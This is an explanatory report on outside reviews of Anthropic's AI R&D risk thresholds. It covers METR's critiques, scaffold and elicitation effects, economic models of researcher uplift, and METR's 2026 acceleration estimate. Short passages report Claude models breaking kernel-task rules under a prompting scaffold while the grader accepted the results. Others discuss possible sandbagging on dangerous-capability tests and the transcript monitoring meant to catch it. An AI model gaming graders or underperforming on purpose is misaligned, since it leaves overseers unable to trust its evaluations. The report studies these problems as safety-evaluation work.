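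METR also questioned the use of AI R&D as a proxy for other fields. It thought the idea was probably right but said Anthropic needed to argue for it, ideally by comparing early signs of automation across several sciences. It isn't obvious which fields will become automatable first. In the same card that placed Opus 4.6 below an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all the company's hacking tests and shown skills the company had expected to see only later. This suggests that ability in one field can arrive earlier than expected while another lags, though it doesn't mean the model could automate cybersecurity research.

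### Why METR agreed anyway

Anthropic gave METR more detail than the Risk Report contained on internal use, the models' scores on a general capability index and mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. METR said this material made the risk look meaningfully lower, but it still needed evidence from outside the company to call the risk very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Claude models and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without this evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the issues as critical.

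The absence of reports is fairly good evidence against full automation. Thousands of companies and laboratories had access to the model, and a group that had automated a whole field of research would have had either trouble keeping it quiet or good reason to publicize it. The absence of reports is weaker evidence against acceleration, because outsiders might notice nothing unusual for months after a developer's research had sped up by half.

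This evidence also came too late to help with the original decision. Anthropic released the model in February, METR began its formal review on 6 March, and the findings appeared on 8 May. METR limited its findings to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview when the review began, so the review never covered the company's strongest model.

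Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, because the two organizations were still trying out the process. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. Their nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic check the review and remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR would have been free to say if it had. In future, METR wants to limit companies to redactions.

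When a company can veto a review's publication, readers have more reason to doubt the review's favourable parts than its critical ones. METR had no obvious motive to invent objections that the company might suppress, but it might have softened its conclusion to get the review published. There is no sign that it did, and a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to call the company's case inadequate.

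### Greenblatt on the previous card, and the other developers

Ryan Greenblatt had come to a similar view of the card for Claude Opus 4.5. He accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the threshold, but would have been much less sure based on the card alone. His confidence depended on METR's time horizons, on the assumption that the model was a fairly small step up from earlier ones, and on guesses about how Anthropic had run its tests and survey.

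Greenblatt objected in particular to Anthropic's survey rule, which allowed the company to treat the threshold as not crossed even if nearly half of respondents thought the model could automate a junior researcher's job. He argued that if a quarter had thought so, that would have been strong evidence that the model might be able to, but it could still have passed as safe. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, to survey people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and to build tasks that take a person a week or more.

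Greenblatt blamed Anthropic for only part of this, since nobody knows how to measure these abilities well. He thought it would be fairly reasonable for a company to say openly that it was making its best guess and no longer offering much assurance. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said more broadly that question-and-answer tests were becoming a weak basis for ruling out any danger, and that the alternatives were quick staff surveys or slow, expensive trials.

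Critics have been harsher about other companies, though often only in passing. Mowshowitz called everyone else's evaluations "substantially worse" than Anthropic's, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic was probably doing better than its competitors. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that relying on a survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thought the policy would probably have required a pause in development, and expected the same to be true of OpenAI.

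Some of METR's objections apply directly to the other developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex gave no pass marks for AI research, so a reader can't tell how close the model came to passing. Showing that a model can't replace a research team wouldn't be enough to rule out that it has reached Google's separate acceleration level.

Anthropic also gets more detailed criticism because it discloses more. For example, METR could identify the missing survey answer only because Anthropic had told it about the respondent. Critics could correct much less if a company published only its conclusion.

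### What a productivity claim implies about a test

If a company's staff regularly get an agent to do research tasks that it failed in the company's own safety tests, the testers probably didn't bring out the model's full ability. The test score is then only a lower bound. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs an upper bound, which means allowing for what better elicitation might add:

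best score + largest plausible gain from better elicitation < threshold

On the hard software problems, Opus 4.6 would have reached the mark with a score about 6% higher. In the same card, Anthropic reports running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex with two different scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line environment. The model scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own, a relative gain of about 12%. The tests are different, so the gain might not carry over, but an ordinary change of scaffold can raise a score by more than Opus 4.6 needed.

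A productivity claim is evidence of weak elicitation only if staff and testers used the same model on comparable tasks, with comparable help from people. Any of these conditions can fail to hold.

A company-wide figure usually covers several models. When Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in a given month, it doesn't break the figure down by version, so the figure can't show that the tests of one model were too weak. The testers may also have used versions that the staff never saw. Anthropic tests several snapshots from a model's training, including some without safety training, and considers the best scores from any of them in its assessment. The assumption that a productivity claim and the tests concern the same model is safest when the claim names a single model, as with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview.

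Staff also choose which tasks to give an agent. After a few weeks, an engineer learns which jobs it does well and keeps the rest for herself. Her productivity can rise sharply even if the agent would fail most of a fixed set of research problems. Testers choose their tasks in advance, and these may include ones the agent does badly.

Real work can also expose limits that tests miss. When Anthropic looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of research tasks that the model had failed to complete and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence of whether the model could replace such a researcher than a survey is, because it consists of actual failures under normal working conditions. But Anthropic published neither the number of failures nor any examples, so outsiders can't tell whether they were common or whether a better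 scaffold would have prevented them.

The premise about human help fails most often. Agents typically work alone in tests, but at work people often step in, as OpenAI's researchers did on many of the longer tasks. A model can therefore increase productivity a lot even if its low test score accurately measures what it can do by itself.

This matters less when the threshold concerns acceleration. Any measure of whether a company's research is moving twice as fast has to include the help that people give the agent, which a test of the agent alone leaves out. The results staff get with the model are then more relevant than its unaided score, provided that someone measures them properly.

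### The scaffold as a test case

Anthropic's kernel test comes close to satisfying all three premises, because the model and the task were the same and the only reported change was the scaffold. The standard scaffold had understated Opus 4.6's ability by a factor of more than two. Opus 4.6's best speedup with that scaffold was 190-fold, lower than the 252-fold speedup that Anthropic had reported as the best result for Opus 4.5, an older and generally weaker model. Ranking the two models by these results would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

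In the Opus 4.5 survey, most participants said they would rather lose that model than lose Claude Code, the scaffold they used it in. Anthropic concluded that the scaffold contributed more to participants' productivity than the model did. The answer doesn't quite support this, because someone who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have gone back to the previous Claude model, while someone who lost Claude Code would have had to change how they worked. But if Anthropic was even partly right, a test that uses a different scaffold leaves out much of what makes the agent useful to Anthropic's staff.

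A scaffold can also make a score too high by encouraging the model to break a task's rules, and a score earned that way is not a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic's elicitation scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more to succeed. On two other versions of the kernel task, which restricted the methods a model could use, this often led Claude models to break the rules, and the grading software accepted the results. Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable.

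Models could also fail on purpose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found no explicit case of Opus 4.6 holding back, but Anthropic conceded that they could easily have missed sufficiently subtle underperformance. Mowshowitz thought a better defence was to compare scores for dangerous abilities with scores for related harmless ones and investigate any that looked inconsistent with the others.

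### What a card would have to disclose

System cards often leave out details that readers need to judge how far a score might fall below the model's real ability. Anthropic described its elicitation for Opus 4.6's AI R&D tests in one paragraph, copied word for word from the Opus 4.5 card.

| Detail | Why it matters | What Anthropic gave for the AI R&D tests of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | It more than doubled the best result on the kernel task | The labels "standard" and "experimental", without a description of either |
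| Tools | An agent may fail for want of a program that staff use every day | "Various tools", without naming them |
| Budget | On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort | A "limited training budget" on one task, without a figure, and no limit on tokens or cost |
| Number of attempts | The best of 30 attempts may be far above the typical one | 30 attempts per test, usually with the best score reported, and charts showing the spread on several tasks |
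| Human baseline | It shows what a score means in terms of a person's work | Estimated hours for most tasks, but not how many experts it consulted or whether anyone timed them |

Anthropic gave more detail elsewhere in the same card. It named the main programs available to the model in the hacking tests. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that helps to sell the model, it described the test fully, listing the scaffold, the hardware, the rule for time limits and the number of runs (1,335). It may have taken less trouble over the AI R&D suites because they were private and nearly obsolete, but the verdict on Opus 4.5 had partly depended on them only three months earlier.

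For a survey, the equivalent details would be the exact questions, the answer options, how respondents were chosen, how long they had used the model and what happened in any follow-up. METR found most of its objections by looking at the questions and answer options, neither of which Anthropic had published in full.

There is a case against publishing everything. The policy analyst Dean Ball wanted to know more about the scaffold that had doubled the kernel result. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, wasn't sure he would release the scaffold in Anthropic's place, since anyone who had it could get more out of the model. But he hoped the survey respondents knew about it. If they didn't, they were forecasting three months of improvements without knowing what the company had already achieved.

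A developer can avoid this problem by giving the budget and the number of attempts without publishing the code, or by showing the code to an outside reviewer. METR's access to the questionnaire was similar. But such reviews are not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 edition when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so at least next time.

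## Can AI write most of the code while progress less than doubles?

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes all of her code instantly, the same work takes her 20 hours, so she can do at most twice as much in a week.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization in *When AI builds itself*. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a share *p* of the time goes to work that AI makes *s* times as fast, then

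speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 8, the speedup is about 1.8, and it can't exceed 2 however large *s* is. If coding took only 30% of the time, the limit would be about 1.4. The formula doesn't include the share of code that AI writes.

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code while less than doubling its engineers' productivity. This could happen without a drop in code quality, because engineers do a lot besides coding, and by Amdahl's law the time they spend on that other work limits the overall speedup. One reader of the post thought the guess could be true only if code quality had fallen a long way.

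But the law assumes a fixed mix of work, in which every experiment needs the same amount of code. That mix has changed at Anthropic, where engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure overstates the gain. Estimating how much the extra code contributed requires a rule for how research output depends on code and other inputs.

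### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, took such a rule from economics. It is called the Cobb-Douglas production function, and it relates the amount produced to the amounts of the things that go into producing it:

*Y* = *c*^*β* × *n*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *c* is the amount of code, *n* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Let *M* be the factor by which code output has grown, and assume that the amount of other work stays the same. Researcher uplift, *U*, is then

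*U* = *M*^*β*

An uplift of *U* means that AI is as useful as having everyone work *U* times as fast at everything. Kwa used *M* = 8 and set *β* at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. These values give an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This is above Amdahl's limit of 2 because extra code now increases output even without extra work of other kinds. For example, a researcher might test six versions of an idea instead of one. Each further addition of code increases output by less, so eight times the code gives less than three times the output.

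The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes how easily code can replace other work. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which this depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Cobb-Douglas is the case where *σ* = 1. When *σ* is low, code and other work are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, and when *σ* is high, they are substitutes, meaning that one can readily replace the other.

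The uplift hardly depends on *σ*. If code and other work are complements, researchers gain little from extra code alone, so they should spend less of their time coding. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if coding had become much faster. At *σ* = 0.5, researchers would write code 23 times as fast, cut the share of their time spent coding from 50% to 17%, and use the freed hours to do about two-thirds more of everything else, for an uplift of 2.75. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers should spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the eightfold rise. At *σ* = 3, they would write code just over four times as fast and spend 95% of their time on it, with almost no time for other work, for an uplift of 3.07.

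The uplift is therefore nearly the same whether researchers get a huge speedup on something that matters less or a moderate speedup on something that matters more. The two results are this close only because the code figure is near 7.39, the square of the mathematical constant *e*, which is where Kwa's title comes from. The match also depends on knowing how much code people produced. If Anthropic had reported only that its staff write code eight times as fast, the same formulas would give an uplift between 2.2 (at *σ* = 0.5) and 4.5 (at *σ* = 2).

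Strict complements, with *σ* at zero, can't produce an eightfold rise in code. Every experiment then needs fixed amounts of code and other work, as Amdahl's law assumes. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend her whole week on the other work, do twice as much of it, and run twice as many experiments. She would need only twice as much code for these and have no reason to write more. Since Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, either experiments don't need code in fixed proportion to other work, or much of the new code isn't contributing to research in the way the old code did.

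### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Faster researchers don't improve models at the same rate because, as Anthropic notes in the Mythos Preview card, promising ideas have to prove themselves at large scale, which takes computing power. Greenblatt's post on the card for Redwood Research offers a formula for the combined effect:

*R* = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*R* is the speed of AI research relative to what it would be without AI, and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The two exponents add up to one, so if staff worked twice as fast and had twice the computing power, research would go twice as fast. Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration due to AI, so *C* stays at 1. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt doesn't account for discoveries getting harder to make as the easy ones run out, so *R* is strictly the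 rate at which research effort goes in.

Kwa stops here. Greenblatt adds another step, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, whatever their researchers discover. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, the pace of progress, *P*, is

*P* = (2/3) × *R* + 1/3

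With *R* at 1.77, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as before. At the old rate, eight months of a year's progress came from algorithms and four from bigger training runs. Research at 1.77 times the speed turns the eight months into about 14 and leaves the four unchanged, so the company makes about 18 months of progress in a year.

Because of this extra step, Kwa and Greenblatt give different figures. Kwa estimates that doubling research speed takes an uplift of about 3.5, and Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress takes about 5.3. The figures are consistent, since Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one, which presumably includes gains from bigger training runs, so 5.3 is the more relevant figure.

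Keeping *C* at 1 is right for judging what AI has contributed, but it doesn't show how fast research is going. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which would by itself make research about 1.6 times as fast annually. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast, and AI would account for only a doubling. He finds this alarming because a company's research could be moving very quickly before it met a threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

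All these results assume that a line of AI-written code does as much as a line written by a person. Kwa checked this against METR's 2025 trial, where ten programmers had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished changes added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. If AI code at Anthropic also took 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold, the uplift to 2.1 and the pace of progress to 1.33.

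The other inputs are just as uncertain. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 on researcher uplift somewhat plausible, and Kwa has "substantial uncertainty" about *β*. The table gives the pace of progress for several combinations of these inputs.

| Code output | Coding share of time, *β* | Uplift, *U* | Pace with exponent 0.3 | Pace with exponent 0.55 | Pace with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
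| All lines (*M* = 8) | 0.3 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| All lines (*M* = 8) | 0.5 | 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| All lines (*M* = 8) | 0.7 | 4.29 | 1.37 | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| Adjusted for wordiness (*M* = 4.4) | 0.3 | 1.56 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Adjusted for wordiness (*M* = 4.4) | 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Adjusted for wordiness (*M* = 4.4) | 0.7 | 2.81 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |

Progress more than doubles in only one of the 18 combinations, which assumes that researchers spent 70% of their time coding before AI and that labour matters a good deal more than computing power.

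### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

Anthropic's staff put their own gain with Mythos Preview at about fourfold, well above Kwa's 2.83. Part of the trouble in comparing the two is that "productivity uplift" can mean several things. Greenblatt lists four:

- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does now. Kwa's *U* is this kind.
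- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times as many people the company would need, if the new staff had the same skills and knowledge as the current ones and nobody had AI.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI includes measures such as the code share.

A fourfold serial acceleration is worth much more than a fourfold parallel one. If a project needs five experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, hiring four times as many people may hardly shorten it, whereas having everyone work four times as fast shortens it a lot. OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would trade for their agents, which is closer to asking about parallel acceleration. This is another reason not to compare the answer directly with Anthropic's.

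Current work acceleration tends to give the highest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January. It compared the time people spent on tasks with a language model's estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But the method covers only tasks on which people used the agent, many of which they might not have done by hand. Epoch AI treats its own estimates of this type as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

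Suppose an agent takes one hour to make a set of charts that would have taken a researcher 20 hours. Her current work acceleration on that task is 20. But without the agent, she would have made one rough chart in an hour and learned most of what she needed. How fast a company progresses depends on the value of the work. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in a survey by asking people separately about speed and about value, which it defined as what they, their team or their leaders would find valuable.

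Anthropic's survey question excluded projects that people took on only because AI made them easy, so its fourfold figure is better than a plain measure of current work, but it still concerns individuals. One commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out that most employees could become four times as fast without the company moving much faster, if some step that everyone depends on hadn't sped up. The same commenter thought people who have just received a strong new model remember the tasks that used to fill their days and don't yet notice the slower ones now holding them up. Others replied, correctly, that a company can move people and money to whatever is holding it up, though this takes time.

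Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, up from 1.3 with Opus 4.5. Under his formula, a serial acceleration of 1.55 makes progress about 1.18 times as fast. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, lower than the 1.9-fold rise in Anthropic's rate of improvement that METR later reported.

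### The dispute over a tenfold gap

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. Staff reported a fourfold uplift, so that would mean about fortyfold. Greenblatt thought a real fortyfold serial acceleration would do far more than double progress, and his formula puts progress at about 5.4 times as fast. Doubling progress takes only a 5.3-fold uplift under his formula and, by his account, about eightfold under the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group that predicts the course of AI development. Even with an exponent of 0.3, at the low end of what he finds plausible, doubling takes an uplift of about 21-fold, roughly five times what the staff reported.

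Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, but one can work backwards from the claim. If a fortyfold uplift no more than doubles progress in a formula like Greenblatt's, the exponent on uplift would have to be about 0.25. With that exponent, the fourfold uplift that staff reported would speed up progress by about 27%. That would fit Anthropic's statement in the system card, quoted by Kwa, that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling.

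Anthropic may also have used a different kind of formula, in which extra labour adds almost nothing once computing power is the limit. Greenblatt trusts his own formula only up to thirtyfold, and the figure here is forty. He himself raises another possibility, that the survey measured general impressions rather than a defined kind of uplift. A survey answer of forty might then correspond to a real uplift of eight or so. He would accept this explanation but thinks Anthropic should have given it, and he asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it in private.

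The April verdict holds on either estimate, because both imply that doubling progress takes more than a fourfold uplift. The estimates differ on how close Anthropic was to that threshold. By Greenblatt's numbers, a fourfold uplift was already three-quarters of what a doubling would take, and one more strong model could have supplied the rest. By Anthropic's estimate, it was a tenth of what was needed.

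Greenblatt also criticized a related argument in the card. Anthropic reasoned that even if AI had caused the recent rise in its capability index, the models responsible would be the earlier ones that helped build Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself. He thought this was backwards, since if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. He considered the flaw minor or moderate. It seems more serious than that, because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, so the company has to predict how much its newest model will contribute.

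### Does the extra code count?

Kwa lists three reasons the true uplift could be below 2 despite his calculation. One is wordy code, though he doubts this accounts for much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and in his experience the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 should be real. It is still unclear how much of the initial 2.5-fold increase came from wordiness.

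Readers who replied to Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e²* on the discussion site LessWrong estimated that AI uses 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines of code as a person to do the same thing. One suggested testing this by having a model delete every line it can from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. Anthropic has plenty of both kinds of code and could run this test cheaply.

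Another problem is code that works but barely matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce, for example, a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a second complete statistical analysis to check a single result. Kwa allowed for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes work much more. If low-stakes code took 70% of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise in total output means people write low-stakes code about 14 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.4 times as fast. The uplift then falls from 2.83 to 2.39. It stays between 2.33 and 2.66 for every split he finds plausible, but also correcting for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

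Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, gave these problems more weight. He estimated that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. With *β* at 0.5, this gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric.

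Some of the code may also be valuable without helping research. A LessWrong commenter suggested that most of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but don't improve the next model. If so, an uplift calculated from the company's new code would partly measure how fast Anthropic builds products.

The third problem is that researchers may not spend their time in the way that gets the most research done. Kwa assumes that they do, and infers from their choice to write the extra code that it must be fairly useful. But writing code with an agent can be fun, managers may encourage it, and a rising line count is easy to show off. The LessWrong commenter observed that the argument can also be run in reverse, so that someone who is sure the extra code can't be that useful will conclude that researchers are using their time badly. The eightfold figure is compatible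 with either view.

Kwa thinks it unlikely that AI has sped up a small part of coding enormously and done nothing for the rest. If that part had taken a quarter of all coding time, or an eighth of the working week, making it instant would raise output by only 14%. Part of his evidence is that programmers had become too attached to AI for METR to run a proper trial. That does suggest large benefits. But many of the programmers METR (2026) recruited withheld only some of their tasks from the trial, which they would be unlikely to do if AI helped about equally with all of them. The evidence therefore supports a gain that is substantial but very uneven.

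The calculations so far assume that AI doesn't help with the half of the work that isn't coding. It surely helps somewhat, for instance with reading papers and analysing results. If it made this work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. If it made this work twice as fast, the uplift would be 4, which is what Anthropic's staff reported, so their answer is more plausible than it seems when compared with the code figure. AI would have to make this work about three and a half times as fast to bring the uplift to 5.3 and double the pace of progress.

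In the spring, Anthropic didn't think AI was close to that. Kwa quotes it as writing that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. A programmer who replied to him described much the same situation in product development, where their team can try many more ideas than before but has good ones about as often.

### How much the calculation settles

An AI can write most of a company's code while progress less than doubles, and this requires no strained assumptions. With the inputs Kwa and Greenblatt prefer, the eightfold rise in code corresponds to about 1.5 times the pace of progress. The two are easier still to reconcile for April, because the company's first-quarter figure was 5.8, which gives about 1.4 times the pace. The two statements can differ without Anthropic having invented its coding figures or hidden its progress.

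An estimate from Amodei offers slight independent support. In a February interview, quoted by a commenter on the Redwood Research post, he put the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The same formulas give a speedup of 19% for the last quarter of 2025, when code output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Amodei didn't explain how he got his number or exactly what it covered, so the match could easily be luck.

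However, every result in the table, from a 9% speedup to more than double, is consistent with the eightfold figure, so consistency is a weak test. Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5, and Greenblatt thinks it is about 1.55. Neither has access to the records needed to tell which estimate is closer, and both rely on judgement for their exponents and time shares.

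The calculation also becomes much less stable as the code figure grows. Anthropic's prospectus put code volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If that were the same measure as before, Cobb-Douglas would give an uplift of 6.7 and a pace of progress of about 2.2, above the threshold. But because 45 is so far from 7.39, the result depends heavily on *σ*. At *σ* = 0.5 the uplift is about 3.7 and the pace 1.7, while at *σ* = 2 they are about 12 and 3. By the autumn, a reader could no longer tell from code volume alone whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

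Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing the share of working time its researchers now spend on code. If that share is about the same as before AI, *σ* is close to 1 and Kwa's simple formula is roughly right. If it has fallen a lot, that would mean code and other work are complements and the extra code is worth less than it seems. Anthropic can probably estimate the share already, since it keeps detailed records of how its staff use Claude.

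## What did outside investigators find inside Anthropic?

METR examined many of Anthropic's internal records in the autumn of 2026, including data on how its staff use AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, is the most direct outside estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and found that people still ran the research. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

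### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount, agent spending and which employees had contributed to which advances. Anthropic also made available two employees who, METR believed, knew more than anyone else there about measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

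The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place such models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access. METR didn't ask to try the models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

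Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, so the assessment can't show whether safety research has kept up. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest because one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

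### Measuring a change of slope

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As in the Mythos Preview card, METR compared how fast scores rose before and after a bend in the trend. It put the bend in October 2025 and estimated that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gained as much in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

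One unusually strong model can make a steady trend look as if it has accelerated. In the spring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models. Those models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line. Anthropic might therefore have made a single jump, perhaps by training a larger model, and otherwise kept its old pace.

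The two explanations predict different scores for later models. After a single jump, the best models should stay about six points above the old line. If the slope instead became 1.9 times as steep, they should be about 12 points above it after a year. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out the single jump. Brinsa describes METR's position more cautiously, saying those scores made a lasting change look more plausible.

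METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's most recent one, a 1.7-fold acceleration reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said this was because it had included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### A wider range than the interval suggests

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to construct the index. The index places tasks on a scale of difficulty, so when a new model solves tasks that earlier models failed, its score rises by an amount that depends on how much harder those tasks are. Nobody can observe that difference directly. Brinsa reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally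 well.

An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, some of the apparent speedup would be measurement error.

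METR based its overall judgement on other evidence as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that the true speedup was probably around twofold, but said they wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Even 1.3 is above the 1.1 that some versions of the index allow, presumably because of the other evidence. Anthropic redacted much of that evidence, so readers who want to rule out a very small speedup have to trust METR.

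The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a grader can readily check. Claude-based agents had done very well on a research problem with a score to improve but badly when asked to write an open-ended paper, so progress on one kind of task may be weak evidence of progress on the other. METR listed the index's focus on checkable tasks as a reason the estimated acceleration might be too high. Another reason was that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast.

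METR could also be underestimating it. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the strongest models harder to measure.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR, which had the training data, was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Computing power could still have contributed to progress. If a company triples its training computing power every year, its models improve partly for that reason, but the old trend already includes that benefit. Computing power would have to start growing faster, say fivefold a year, to explain a steeper trend.

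The remaining causes are harder to separate. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. This is a serious possibility at a company whose staff had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. More computing power for experiments could also have contributed, and METR's confident statement covers only computing power used for training. A run of good ideas, whether from people or AI, would produce the same rise in scores.

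Brinsa reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. METR called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. For late 2025, however, METR thought other factors had probably played a large role. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim in the April system card that the first rise in its index came mainly from human research.

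If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7), slightly short of a doubling. But METR's uncertainty about both the 1.9 and the 80% is much larger than the difference between 1.7 and 2.

These results are hard to reconcile with the lower estimates that outsiders made from code output and staff reports. Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, to a pace of about 1.4, and Greenblatt's own estimate, 1.55, to about 1.2. Both men estimated the effect of spring and summer models, whereas METR measured the average slope over a year that began when the models were much weaker. Either AI helped researchers more than Kwa and Greenblatt thought, or a given amount of help speeds up progress more than the formula implies, or METR attributed too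 much of the acceleration to AI.

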